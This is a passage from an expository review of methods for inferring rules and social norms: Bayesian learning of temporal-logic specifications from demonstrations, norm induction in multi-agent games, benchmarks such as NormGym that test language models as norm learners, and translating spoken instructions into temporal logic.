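### Why a habit looks like a rule

The fork rule follows from the likelihood. Four violations cancel sixteen of the 67 demonstrations that satisfied the rule. The remaining 51 each contribute a factor of two in the rule's favor, and no reasonable prior could outweigh 2⁵¹. By the same arithmetic, the chains prior should have produced the fork rule too, so its better result may be partly due to the sampler not reaching the stricter formula.

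More generally, if one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations, any regularity that people break less than a fifth of the time will eventually look like a rule. Suppose a household has no rule about plates, but the plate happens to go down first on 18 evenings out of 20. If the prior odds are 1 to 8, the odds for the plate-first formula become 2¹⁸ ÷ 2⁸ ÷ 2³ = 2⁷, or 128 to 1 in favour, despite the two violations.

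The size principle assumes that the teacher picks at random among all the acceptable ways to do the task, but people don't. They tend to use their right hand, start with whatever is on top of the pile, and repeat what they did yesterday. The likelihood has no term for such habits, so the regularities they produce count as evidence for a formula that requires them. More demonstrations from the same person make the error worse, and demonstrations from many people help only if their habits differ.

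Another problem is that an ordering clause in the template has the form "if the meal calls for a fork, then …", so it is automatically true at a meal without a fork. The likelihood counts clauses whether or not their conditions are met, so a bowl of soup eaten with a spoon counts as evidence that forks go down before spoons.

The 2021 version of the method also accepts demonstrations labelled as failures and computes their likelihood by the same kind of counting. For a formula with N clauses, 2ᴺ − 1 of the 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses violate the formula, so correctly rejecting a failed demonstration gives it a factor of 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1). If a teacher puts the bowl down first and says "this is wrong", the plate-first formula gets a factor of 4/3, while the bowl formula accepts the trace and gets only ε, so a single failure of this kind can establish a rule.

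A failed demonstration cannot rule out a superfluous clause, because a formula with an extra clause rejects everything that the formula without it rejects, and so classifies every failed demonstration of the true task correctly. Each failure only slightly favors the shorter formula, because the factor 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1) shrinks as the number of clauses *N* grows. Between formulas of 12 and 13 clauses, this preference is about one part in ten thousand per failure. To rule out the fork rule, the robot needs to see a *successful* demonstration in which the spoon goes down first.

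Shah and colleagues' own test with failures fits this argument. They simulated 24 air-combat training exercises, and an expert acting as mission commander judged whether each had achieved three objectives. They trained the method on 18 exercises at a time and used it to predict the expert's verdicts on the other six. Its F1 scores with the chains prior were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 for the three objectives, compared with 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 for recurrent neural networks. However, the networks mostly predicted the most common verdict, and 18 examples are very few for training a neural network.

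The third objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The formula inferred from all 24 exercises included this condition, but it also required the strike aircraft to reach their target and release their weapons, and 75% of the enemy aircraft to be shot down. The extra requirements are unrelated to the objective, but they were usually met in the exercises that went well.

### Comparing the teacher with chance

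*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) judges a formula by how much more often the teacher satisfied it than someone acting at random would have. The paper derives the formula's likelihood from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committed probability distribution that agrees with what is known. Here, the known quantity is the rate *p* at which the teacher satisfies the formula. If random actions in the same environment satisfy it at rate *q*, each demonstration that satisfies the formula multiplies the formula's likelihood by *p*/*q*, and each one that violates it multiplies the likelihood by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

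In practice *p* is the share of the demonstrations that satisfied the formula. If all of them did, *p* is 1 and each demonstration contributes a factor of 1/*q*. If each of the formula's *N* clauses also halves the chance that random actions succeed, then *q* = 1/2ᴺ and the factor is 2ᴺ, as in Shah and colleagues' method. They are in effect guessing *q* from the length of the formula, while Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues calculate it.

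The calculation makes a large difference when the environment explains the regularity. Suppose a robot wandering the kitchen at random would always put out both dishes eventually, but would reach the plates first nine times in ten because they are in the nearer cupboard. Then *q* is 0.9 for the plate-first formula and 1 for the bowl formula. Each plate-first demonstration multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, so bringing odds of 1 to 8 to even takes twenty in a row instead of three.

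For the household that put the plate first on 18 evenings out of 20, the two methods give these odds for the plate-first formula against the bowl formula:

| Method | Plates in the nearer cupboard (*q* = 0.9) | Cupboards equally near (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Size principle | 128 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 to 8 | about 200 to 1 |

When the plates are nearer, the household puts the plate first exactly as often as expected by chance, so the evidence doesn't change the prior odds. When the cupboards are equally near, the maximum-entropy method favors the rule even more strongly than the size principle does, because nothing in the kitchen explains the pattern. The method can discount a pattern caused by the kitchen's layout, but it would treat a teacher's habit as a rule that the teacher manages to follow 90% of the time.

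Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method requires the robot to have a model of the environment, including the probabilities of what follows each action, while Shah and colleagues' method requires only the traces. Calculating *q* can also be very slow, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid doing it for every candidate. If one formula implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stricter formula's *q* is never larger, so the search can skip the other.

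They tested the method on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. The robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava, and five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The search found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, and calculated *q* for only 172 of them. However, it returned only the single best formula, not a probability distribution over formulas. Because it always picks the stricter of two formulas that fit equally well, it is also at least as likely as the size principle to mistake habits for rules, unless a prior counteracts this.

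The original version is inaccurate when actions can fail, because it models the teacher as if they already knew which later actions would fail. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrects this. At each step, its model of the teacher averages over what could happen later, and the more an action improves the chances of satisfying the formula, the more probable the model makes it. A single parameter sets how strongly the modelled teacher favours better actions, and the method adjusts it until the modelled teacher satisfies the formula as often as the real one did.

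This lets the robot learn from a failed attempt, even if nobody has labelled it a failure. In one example, an agent heads for a yellow tile, and wind pushes it onto a red tile that it was evidently trying to avoid. The causal version rated the true task more than three times as likely as the alternatives. The earlier version ranked it last, below the hypothesis that the agent had no task.

In the main experiment, the agent had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping at each step and had to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it got wet. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored each candidate by the natural logarithm of its likelihood, relative to the hypothesis of no task:

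| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Recharge, avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 27 |
| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 4 |
| No task | 0 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The true task is ahead of the runner-up by 12, a factor of about 160,000. The bottom row shows that this method is very different from counting clauses. Under the size principle, a clause that fits every demonstration can only help a formula, but here "avoid lava" alone scores much worse than no task, presumably because an agent with no other concern would have had little reason to travel past the lava to the recharging tile.

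With scores like these, one or two demonstrations may be enough to single out a formula, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia regard as a danger. They consider good priors essential to avoid overfitting, but leave open how to set them and how to choose which candidates to score. Their table has only eight candidates.

### When the trace is wrong

All these methods assume that the robot recorded events correctly. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, instead assume that sensor faults may have changed up to *k* of the true-or-false values in each trace. For each recorded trace, they list all the traces within *k* changes of it. They then look for the shortest formula such that every group from a demonstration of good behaviour contains a trace that satisfies it, and every group from an example of bad behaviour contains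 a trace that violates it. The designer can allow a certain share of the groups to fail this test.

This tolerance can make the method discount a real counterexample. The only kind of trace that distinguishes the plate-first formula from the bowl formula has the bowl on the table at step 1 and the plate joining it at step 2. With three steps and two propositions, the trace has six values, and changing one of them puts the plate on the table at step 1 as well. The changed trace satisfies the plate-first formula, so with *k* = 1 the original no longer counts against that formula. A probability for each sensor error would let the robot judge whether a misreading was more plausible than an exception, but Fahim and colleagues treat all the traces in a group alike and return one formula without a probability.

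Their results, which they call preliminary, are modest. In one set of four tests, the true rule for an air-conditioning system was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of these tests, the method learned that if the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied, which reverses the direction of the rule and omits the condition that the room is hot. The method did not recover the exact formula in any of the four tests, or in six others with standard LTL patterns. It usually came closer than an existing method that allows for wrong labels but not for wrong traces, but it was slower in nearly every test. The longest took 73 seconds, compared with about four for the existing method.

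### What perfect demonstrations leave open

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, consider how much a robot could learn from ideal data. The task is represented by a reward machine. The learner sees neither the rewards nor the machine's internal state, but it knows the probability of each action the expert might take in every state, after every sequence of propositions up to some length. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the machine must be in a different internal state after each. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and finds the smallest machine consistent with them.

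Shehab and colleagues proved that, with long enough histories, this recovers the machine up to what they call policy equivalence, meaning that the recovered machine and the true one lead to the same best behaviour in the environment where the expert acted. A length equal to the number of states in the environment times the square of the largest number of internal states the machine might have is enough. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, this is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice six steps were enough, and all six solutions were the true machine with its internal states renamed.

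In another example, the expert's behaviour was not enough to identify the true machine. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second, without passing through a forbidden arrangement on the way. Success brought a reward forever, while passing through the forbidden arrangement brought a small reward once and then nothing. After either outcome, all actions were equally good, so the robot acted at random. Its behaviour was therefore the same after success as after failure, and more than 1,000 machines with four internal states fitted the expert's behaviour. Only one machine with three internal states fitted, apart from renaming, but it was simpler than the true one.

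The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. Usually the learner has to estimate them from a limited set of demonstrations, a case that Shehab and colleagues leave to future work.

The table-setting robot faces the same limit. Suppose its designer did list *Bowl* → *Plate*, so that "the bowl must never stand on the bare table" is a candidate alongside the plate-first formula. As long as nobody takes dishes away, both rules lead to the same behavior. Both formulas have two clauses, so under the size principle every demonstration multiplies their likelihoods by the same amount, and the odds between them remain the prior odds. The maximum-entropy method does not change the odds either, because random actions in that kitchen satisfy both formulas equally often. The robot could tell them apart only if something in the kitchen changed, such as a guest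 removing the plate, or if it asked the household.

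## Inferring norms from how others behave

When people demonstrate a task, a robot can assume that their actions serve the task. People rarely demonstrate norms on purpose. A robot in a shared flat sees people cooking, eating and leaving for work, and most of what they do follows from their own aims. Someone who walks past a carrot on the counter may not like carrots. But if a hungry person opens the fridge, looks at a slice of cake with a flatmate's name on it and makes toast instead, their own aims don't explain the choice, whereas a norm against taking other people's food does.

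Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) build a learning method on this idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. The learner knows what reward a person is pursuing, works out how to collect as much of it as possible, and looks for a constraint that forbids the rewarding actions the person passed up. If it sees only one task, it tends to forbid everything the person didn't do. For example, someone who only makes toast never opens the oven, so the oven looks forbidden. Watching several tasks in the same kitchen corrects this, because a person who bakes will use the oven but still won't break the plates.

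*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes an algorithm that infers a person's goal from their actions instead of being given it. The algorithm then lists the other plans that would have achieved the goal and treats anything that occurs only in those plans as possibly prohibited. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although the connection exists, there may be a norm against it. But travellers may avoid London just because it is expensive. The algorithm ignores costs, which Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge can produce false norms. It returns a list of norms without probabilities. In the basic version, a single violation eliminates a candidate norm, while an extended version counts the cases for and against each candidate.

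### How people infer norms

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) studied how people separate norms from desires. They gave 200 American adults two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey sees this and may or may not ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street. Darcy sees this and may or may not object.

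Some participants estimated the ingredients of a Bayesian calculation, such as how likely the norm was before anyone acted, and how likely Bailey was to return the tray with or without a norm and with or without wanting to. Tan and Ong put the average answers into several models. They then compared the results with the judgements of other participants, who had estimated how likely the norm and the characters' desires were after seeing what the characters did. The three main models differ in how a norm affects conduct:

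- Fully connected: a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly.
- Joint effect: norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't change desires.
- Desire mediation: a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

Two simpler models left out either norms or desires. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. Tan and Ong averaged across the two stories only for the main models.

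| Model | Tray | Littering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 | – |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 | – |

The fully connected model has the best average, but only because of the littering story. In the tray story, it came last of the three main models and only matched the model without norms. Tan and Ong regard that result as inconclusive. The answers about the ingredients support the fully connected model more clearly. Participants thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if there was a norm, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also thought a norm made returning the tray more likely whatever Bailey wanted, which contradicts desire mediation.

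The models differ most in how they treat a violation. Under the desire mediation model, Avery dropping the paper is mainly evidence that Avery wanted to drop it, so the estimated probability of a norm falls less than participants' estimates did. The fully connected model came closest to participants' answers. Participants raised their estimates again if Darcy objected. A robot that reasoned this way would treat each violation as some evidence against a norm and each objection as evidence for it.

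The study provides less evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar norm. Many participants were already sure that the norms about trays and litter existed, so seeing others comply could not make them much more confident. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a less familiar setting.

### A game with norms

Tan later helped to build an artificial learner on the same principle. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, start from a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own actions and rewards. Their norm-augmented version gives every agent a belief about which norms are in force and a cost for breaking them. An agent then tries to maximise:

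own reward − the sum, over the norms it breaks, of (probability that the norm is in force × cost of breaking it)

Each norm is a rule that classifies an agent's history as compliant or not. A prohibition consists of a type of action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a cell that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, if more than 30% of the river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. LTL can express both kinds of norm, although the deadline would need a long chain of "next" operators.

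The learner assumes that all other agents know the norms for certain and plan to comply with them while pursuing their own rewards. This assumption is false if some of them are newcomers too, but it saves the learner from having to infer what each agent believes. It also lets the learner pool evidence across agents. If the farmer and the cleaner both leave an apple alone, both observations are evidence for the same norm, but the learner can't infer the cleaner's tastes from the farmer's.

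To update its belief in a norm, the learner calculates how valuable each action would be to the other agent if that norm were the only one in force. It assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. It then compares these probabilities with what the agent would do if there were no norm.

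Suppose the farmer is standing next to an apple on someone else's land and can take it or leave it. In Oldenburg and Tan's settings, eating an apple earns a reward of 1, breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1, and each norm starts with a probability of 0.05. To simplify the arithmetic, we ignore later rewards and the small penalty for moving.

- Without a norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. The farmer leaves it with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27.
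- With a norm against taking it, both options are worth 0, so the farmer leaves it with probability 0.5.

If the farmer leaves the apple, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of 0.5/0.27 ≈ 1.86, from 1:19 to about 1:10, which is a probability of 0.09. Ten refusals bring the probability to 0.96. If the farmer takes the apple, the odds fall by a factor of 0.5/0.73 ≈ 0.68, so it takes about five violations to cancel three refusals. With these settings, the learner expects even a farmer who knows the norm to break it half the time, so a violation counts against the norm much less than it does under Shah and colleagues' likelihood for demonstrations, in which one violation cancels four successes.

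How much a refusal counts depends on how much the farmer wanted the apple:

| Value of the apple to the farmer | Chance of leaving it, no norm | Chance of leaving it, norm | Factor for the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (strong dislike) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.51 |

When a farmer who dislikes apples refuses one, the refusal is almost no evidence of a norm, so the learner needs to know what the other agents want. This is easy in Oldenburg and Tan's game, where an apple is worth the same to everyone, but harder in a real flat. A robot that lived with four vegetarians and assumed everyone likes meat would conclude that the household forbids meat, and every further dinner would make the robot more confident.

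### Treating norms as independent

Oldenburg and Tan list 68 possible norms, too many to keep a probability for every combination, so the learner keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as if no other norm existed. This is a form of mean-field approximation.

Updating each norm separately causes errors when norms overlap. The list includes both "don't take apples on other people's land" and "don't enter other people's land". Ten refusals to step onto someone else's land for an apple fit both norms equally well, so the learner gives each a probability of 0.96. But either norm alone would explain the refusals. If breaking both norms at once is no worse than breaking one, a learner that tracked combinations would split nearly all its belief evenly between the two norms, giving each a probability of only about 0.50. In Oldenburg and Tan's game, the penalties for breaking norms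 add up, so a farmer bound by both is even more likely to refuse, and the correct probability is about 0.76. A learner that updates each norm separately cannot reproduce this effect, known as explaining away, in which support for one explanation reduces the need for another.

### What the learner picked up in 300 steps

In the main learning experiment, the agents lived in a grid world with apple orchards and a river. The river gradually became dirtier, which slowed apple growth. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", were certain of up to five norms and followed them. These were two prohibitions on taking certain apples and three obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. A fourth agent started with a probability of 0.05 for each of the 68 candidate norms, including strange ones such as "if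 you're looking towards the north, don't move", and watched the others for 300 steps.

The learner accepted a norm once its probability reached 0.95. (In other experiments, agents instead drew a random set of norms from their belief and followed those for a while.) Oldenburg and Tan measured recall, the share of the practised norms that the learner accepted, and precision, the share of the accepted norms that the others really practised. With all five norms active, the averages over 13 runs were:

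| Steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner typically accepted about four of the five real norms, along with roughly nine that nobody practised. Oldenburg and Tan point out that learners without a model of the environment need millions of steps to pick up norms. Their learner needed only 300 steps, but it started with a model of the environment and a list of candidate norms that included all the real ones.

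The learner did worst on the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Its average belief in this duty was 0.4 after 300 steps, well above the prior but far below the threshold. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The learner treated the missed payments as evidence that there was no duty, but the duty was just hard to fulfil. The farmer's attempts should have counted as evidence for the duty. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's method for learning tasks can use evidence from failed attempts.

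One of Oldenburg and Tan's two explanations for the false norms is that the learner mistook facts about the environment for rules. Because the agents cleaned the river regularly, it rarely became more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is that dirty. An agent that believed this would stand still when the river most needed cleaning. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

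The other explanation is that norms overlap, and the independence approximation makes this worse. Some of these errors are harmless. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty also fulfils the six duties on the list to clean it at 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%. Each of these counts against the learner's precision, but believing them doesn't change how a cleaner who knows the real duty should act. By contrast, a false ban on entering other people's land would force the learner to take needless detours.

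Oldenburg and Tan suggest inferring a probability for each norm first, then combining these into probabilities for sets of norms, which could restore some explaining away. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies a similar learner to medical data. It adds an outside check called "practice verification" because such learners can acquire norms that serve no purpose.

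Nobody in the experiment imposed sanctions, which are penalties or expressions of disapproval that follow a violation. Sanctions could have helped with both kinds of error. If the cleaner had complained about every missed payment, the learner would have had evidence of a duty even though the farmer kept failing to fulfil it. People seldom complain when someone merely departs from a habit, so a lack of complaints can help tell a habit from a norm.

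### Learning from sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn norms from how other agents behave and which ones are sanctioned. A newcomer to a simulated café has to reach a goal, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. Five to nine other agents are there on their own errands. The café has a hidden norm, and any agent that breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from.

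The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't succeed by recalling ordinary etiquette. They fall into four families:

- Access (12 norms), such as leaving only by the left door.
- Procedure (11 norms), such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms), such as queuing in a zigzag.
- Allocation (11 norms), such as sitting in the area reserved for one's shirt colour.

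The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then freeze its final answer and test it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a library. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds in an episode only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

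| Newcomer | Success in the café (%) | Success in a new place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning program that knows the norm | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Best reinforcement learner | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Planning program that ignores the norm | 0.0 | 0.0 |

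Three other small models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, scored below 2%. For the human figure, Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm, not an average. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, so about four people tried each one. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model succeeded about twice as often when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm rather than from being unable to follow it.

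The table does not cover the newest models, which Li and colleagues did not test. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, when it already had a more powerful model called Fable, according to Axios in *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable, which its page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as its most capable model for technical work.

The reinforcement learners trained for a million steps on each norm and mostly learned to do nothing, waiting on more than half of the steps in the café tests. They lost 20 points for a violation and earned only 10 for reaching a goal, so standing still was safe. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, they completed nearly all their tasks in the café but usually broke the norm.

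The language models' stated beliefs improved most after they received a sanction themselves, less after they saw another agent receive one, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it kept the belief until it received a sanction for a move of its own. The human participants mostly reported relying on watching others, or relying equally on that and on their own violations.

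In NormGym every violation brings a sanction, so a single unpunished move that broke GPT-5.6 Sol's rule was enough to refute it. Even if agents got away with half of their violations, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be 1 in 2¹⁷³. A Bayesian learner given a list of the 50 norms would drop each wrong candidate the first time an agent broke it without a sanction. Li and colleagues did not test such a learner. It would have a large advantage, because the language models had to think of the right rule themselves. But the run with 173 moves shows a different weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already thought of a rule and failed to check it against what it saw.

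The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. They also inferred extra rules, much as Oldenburg and Tan's learner did. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when only one was in force. Of the rules it stated, 43% were unsupported additions and 29% repeated its instructions. In one café it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and off-limits areas.

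Li and colleagues also checked whether the models were just copying what others did. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. The model still followed six of the eight perfectly, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more copying. In the experiment, a language model joins a group that discusses exam questions and has a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol in every message. If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." Some group members also have habits that nobody enforces. Newcomers often adopted these habits along with the norm, and the better they followed the norm, the more habits they copied. They kept copying when Wynn and colleagues limited answers to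 200 words and gave group members wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Under these conditions, both norm-following and accuracy on the questions fell sharply in most versions of the experiment. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside for them.

The type of sanction may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In NormGym, a red X appears on an agent immediately after it breaks a norm. A refusal to reply shows that something in the message was wrong, but the newcomer has to work out what. Everyday disapproval is often closer to the refusal, so NormGym may overestimate how well these models would do among people.

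Training on similar norms helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm raised its accuracy on those judgments from 53% to 80%, but its success rate as a newcomer stayed at zero. When it was also trained to choose its own moves, the success rate rose to 13.7%, but the model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

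## Inferring a formula from an instruction in words

A robot can learn a rule faster from a one-sentence instruction than from watching people. But an instruction that sounds clear to people may correspond to several LTL formulas that allow different behavior.

### One sentence, several formulas

Suppose someone tells the table-setting robot, "Put out the plate and then the bowl while keeping away from the candle." The first half of the sentence is the plate-first formula, F *Bowl* ∧ (¬*Bowl* U *Plate*). If *NearCandle* means that the robot's arm is close to the candle, the second half has at least three readings, each of which joins the plate-first formula with "and":

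| When to keep away from the candle | Formula |
|---|---|
| From now on | G ¬*NearCandle* |
| Until the bowl is down | ¬*NearCandle* U *Bowl* |
| After the plate and before the bowl | G ((*Plate* ∧ ¬*Bowl*) → ¬*NearCandle*) |

A robot that brushes past the candle while carrying the plate breaks the first two rules but not the third. A robot that goes near the candle only after setting the table, in order to light it, breaks only the first. The speaker may also have left out a condition, for example that the candle matters only when lit. The first rule would then be G (*Lit* → ¬*NearCandle*).

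The words "and then" are also hard to translate. A natural translation is F (*Plate* ∧ F *Bowl*), which requires the plate to be on the table at some moment and the bowl to be there at that moment or later. If dishes stay where the robot puts them, a robot that puts down the bowl first and then the plate satisfies this formula, because the bowl is still there when it puts down the plate.

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, built a translator that keeps such alternatives. A parser produces up to 40 grammatical analyses of a sentence, each with a score. The translator turns each analysis into a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), which is similar to LTL but has explicit time intervals. It then adds up the scores of analyses that lead to the same formula and rescales the totals to sum to 1.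 For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", it gave 0.68 to the reading in which the agent must avoid A only on the way to C, and 0.32 to the reading in which it must always avoid A.

These numbers reflect how the parser tends to attach phrases. For the instruction to reach B and then C while avoiding A, the translator assigned 0.99 to the reading that lets the robot cross A on the way to B. If A is a flower bed, very few speakers would intend that reading.

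### Gaps and forks

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, distinguish instructions that allow several answers from instructions that give none. They studied standards for 5G mobile networks, which define the format of each message formally but describe in English what the equipment should do with it. They treat a standard as a state machine and count the next states that the text allows when a given message arrives in a given state. If there is exactly one, the text determines the outcome. The text has a gap if there are none and a fork if there are two or more.

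For example, one procedure lets a unit ask the network's central unit to release a device's connection, but no rule covers a request that names a connection the central unit doesn't hold. This gap needs a new rule, whereas a fork needs a tighter version of a rule that already applies. Either defect matters only if the case can arise and the possible answers lead to visibly different behaviour. Dang and colleagues searched 36 procedures with the help of language models, and experts accepted 185 of the 197 defects they reported. Sixty of these made two independent implementations behave differently. In one case, the same legal message closed a single data session on one implementation and cut the device's whole connection on the other.

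The candle sentence is ambiguous, and a belief over its readings represents that ambiguity well. The sentence also doesn't cover an evening when there is no clean plate. A belief over formulas hides this gap, because an LTL formula is true or false of every trace. All three tabulated readings forbid putting the bowl on the table until a plate arrives. On such an evening, the robot would therefore be certain that nobody may have soup, although the speaker never considered the question.

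### Translating the same sentence many times

A robot can also get its belief about which formula is intended from a language model. It has the model translate the instruction many times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then groups the formulas that are logically equivalent (satisfied by exactly the same traces) and uses each group's share of the translations as the probability of that reading. By contrast, Olson and Forbus's system for learning norms from sentences gave all its readings equal weight.

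The translations have to be grouped by meaning. Suppose six of ten translations express the plate-first formula, with two translations in each of three spellings, and the other four are all spelled F *Bowl*, the bowl formula. Grouping by meaning gives the plate-first formula a share of 0.6. Grouping by spelling splits it into three groups of 0.2 each, which puts the bowl formula ahead with 0.4.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 software requirements five times each, and counted two formulas as the same only if their structure matched exactly. GPT 5.2 had the most correct translations (83%) but the lowest consistency score, partly because it wrote the same rule in different ways.

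In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalise each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, then used a solver to check whether the formulas were equivalent. For 12 of the requirements, they were not all equivalent. One cause was a pair of rules for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, on which the formulas disagreed at exactly 200. Five translations can easily miss a reading, however. If the model produces a particular reading a tenth of the time, the chance that all five translations miss it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

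The model then reworded the 12 requirements until all its translations agreed, but it may have settled on a rule the manufacturer didn't want. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their method doesn't directly measure whether a formula matches what the writer intended.

### From frequency to probability

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) treats an instruction and the formula its user intends as a random pair. In these terms, the robot needs an estimate of how often people who say a given sentence intend each formula. Translating the sentence repeatedly with a model instead estimates how often the model writes each formula, and the two frequencies can be very different. If two thirds of speakers mean one thing and a third mean another, and the model always picks the more common reading, repeated translation will give that reading a probability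 of 1 instead of two thirds.

Some older results suggest that this happens. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) compared people's readings of ambiguous sentences with those of an early model, Codegen-16B. People's preferences depended on the words in the sentence, but the model gave the same extreme probability to most sentences of a given type. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) found that the match between a translator's confidence and its accuracy varied across models and datasets. Frequencies may still be the best signal available from the model alone. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that frequencies were better calibrated on ambiguous questions than the probabilities the model itself assigned to its answers.

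Translations can also agree because the model keeps making the same mistake. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of its translations were right, and four of the six models failed all five times. A typical wrong formula stated when override was permitted but didn't forbid it at other times. Similarly, a robot might translate "you may use the stove except when the children are in the kitchen" as G (¬*Children* → *MayUseStove*), which forbids nothing. Asking the same model again, or a different one, would often give the same formula.

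### Accepting or withholding a translation

A designer who has a record of past instructions and the formulas people intended can measure how much agreement is worth. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, use such a record to decide whether a robot should act on a translation or withhold it. They give each translation a score from 0 to 1, where higher is more suspicious, by averaging two tests:

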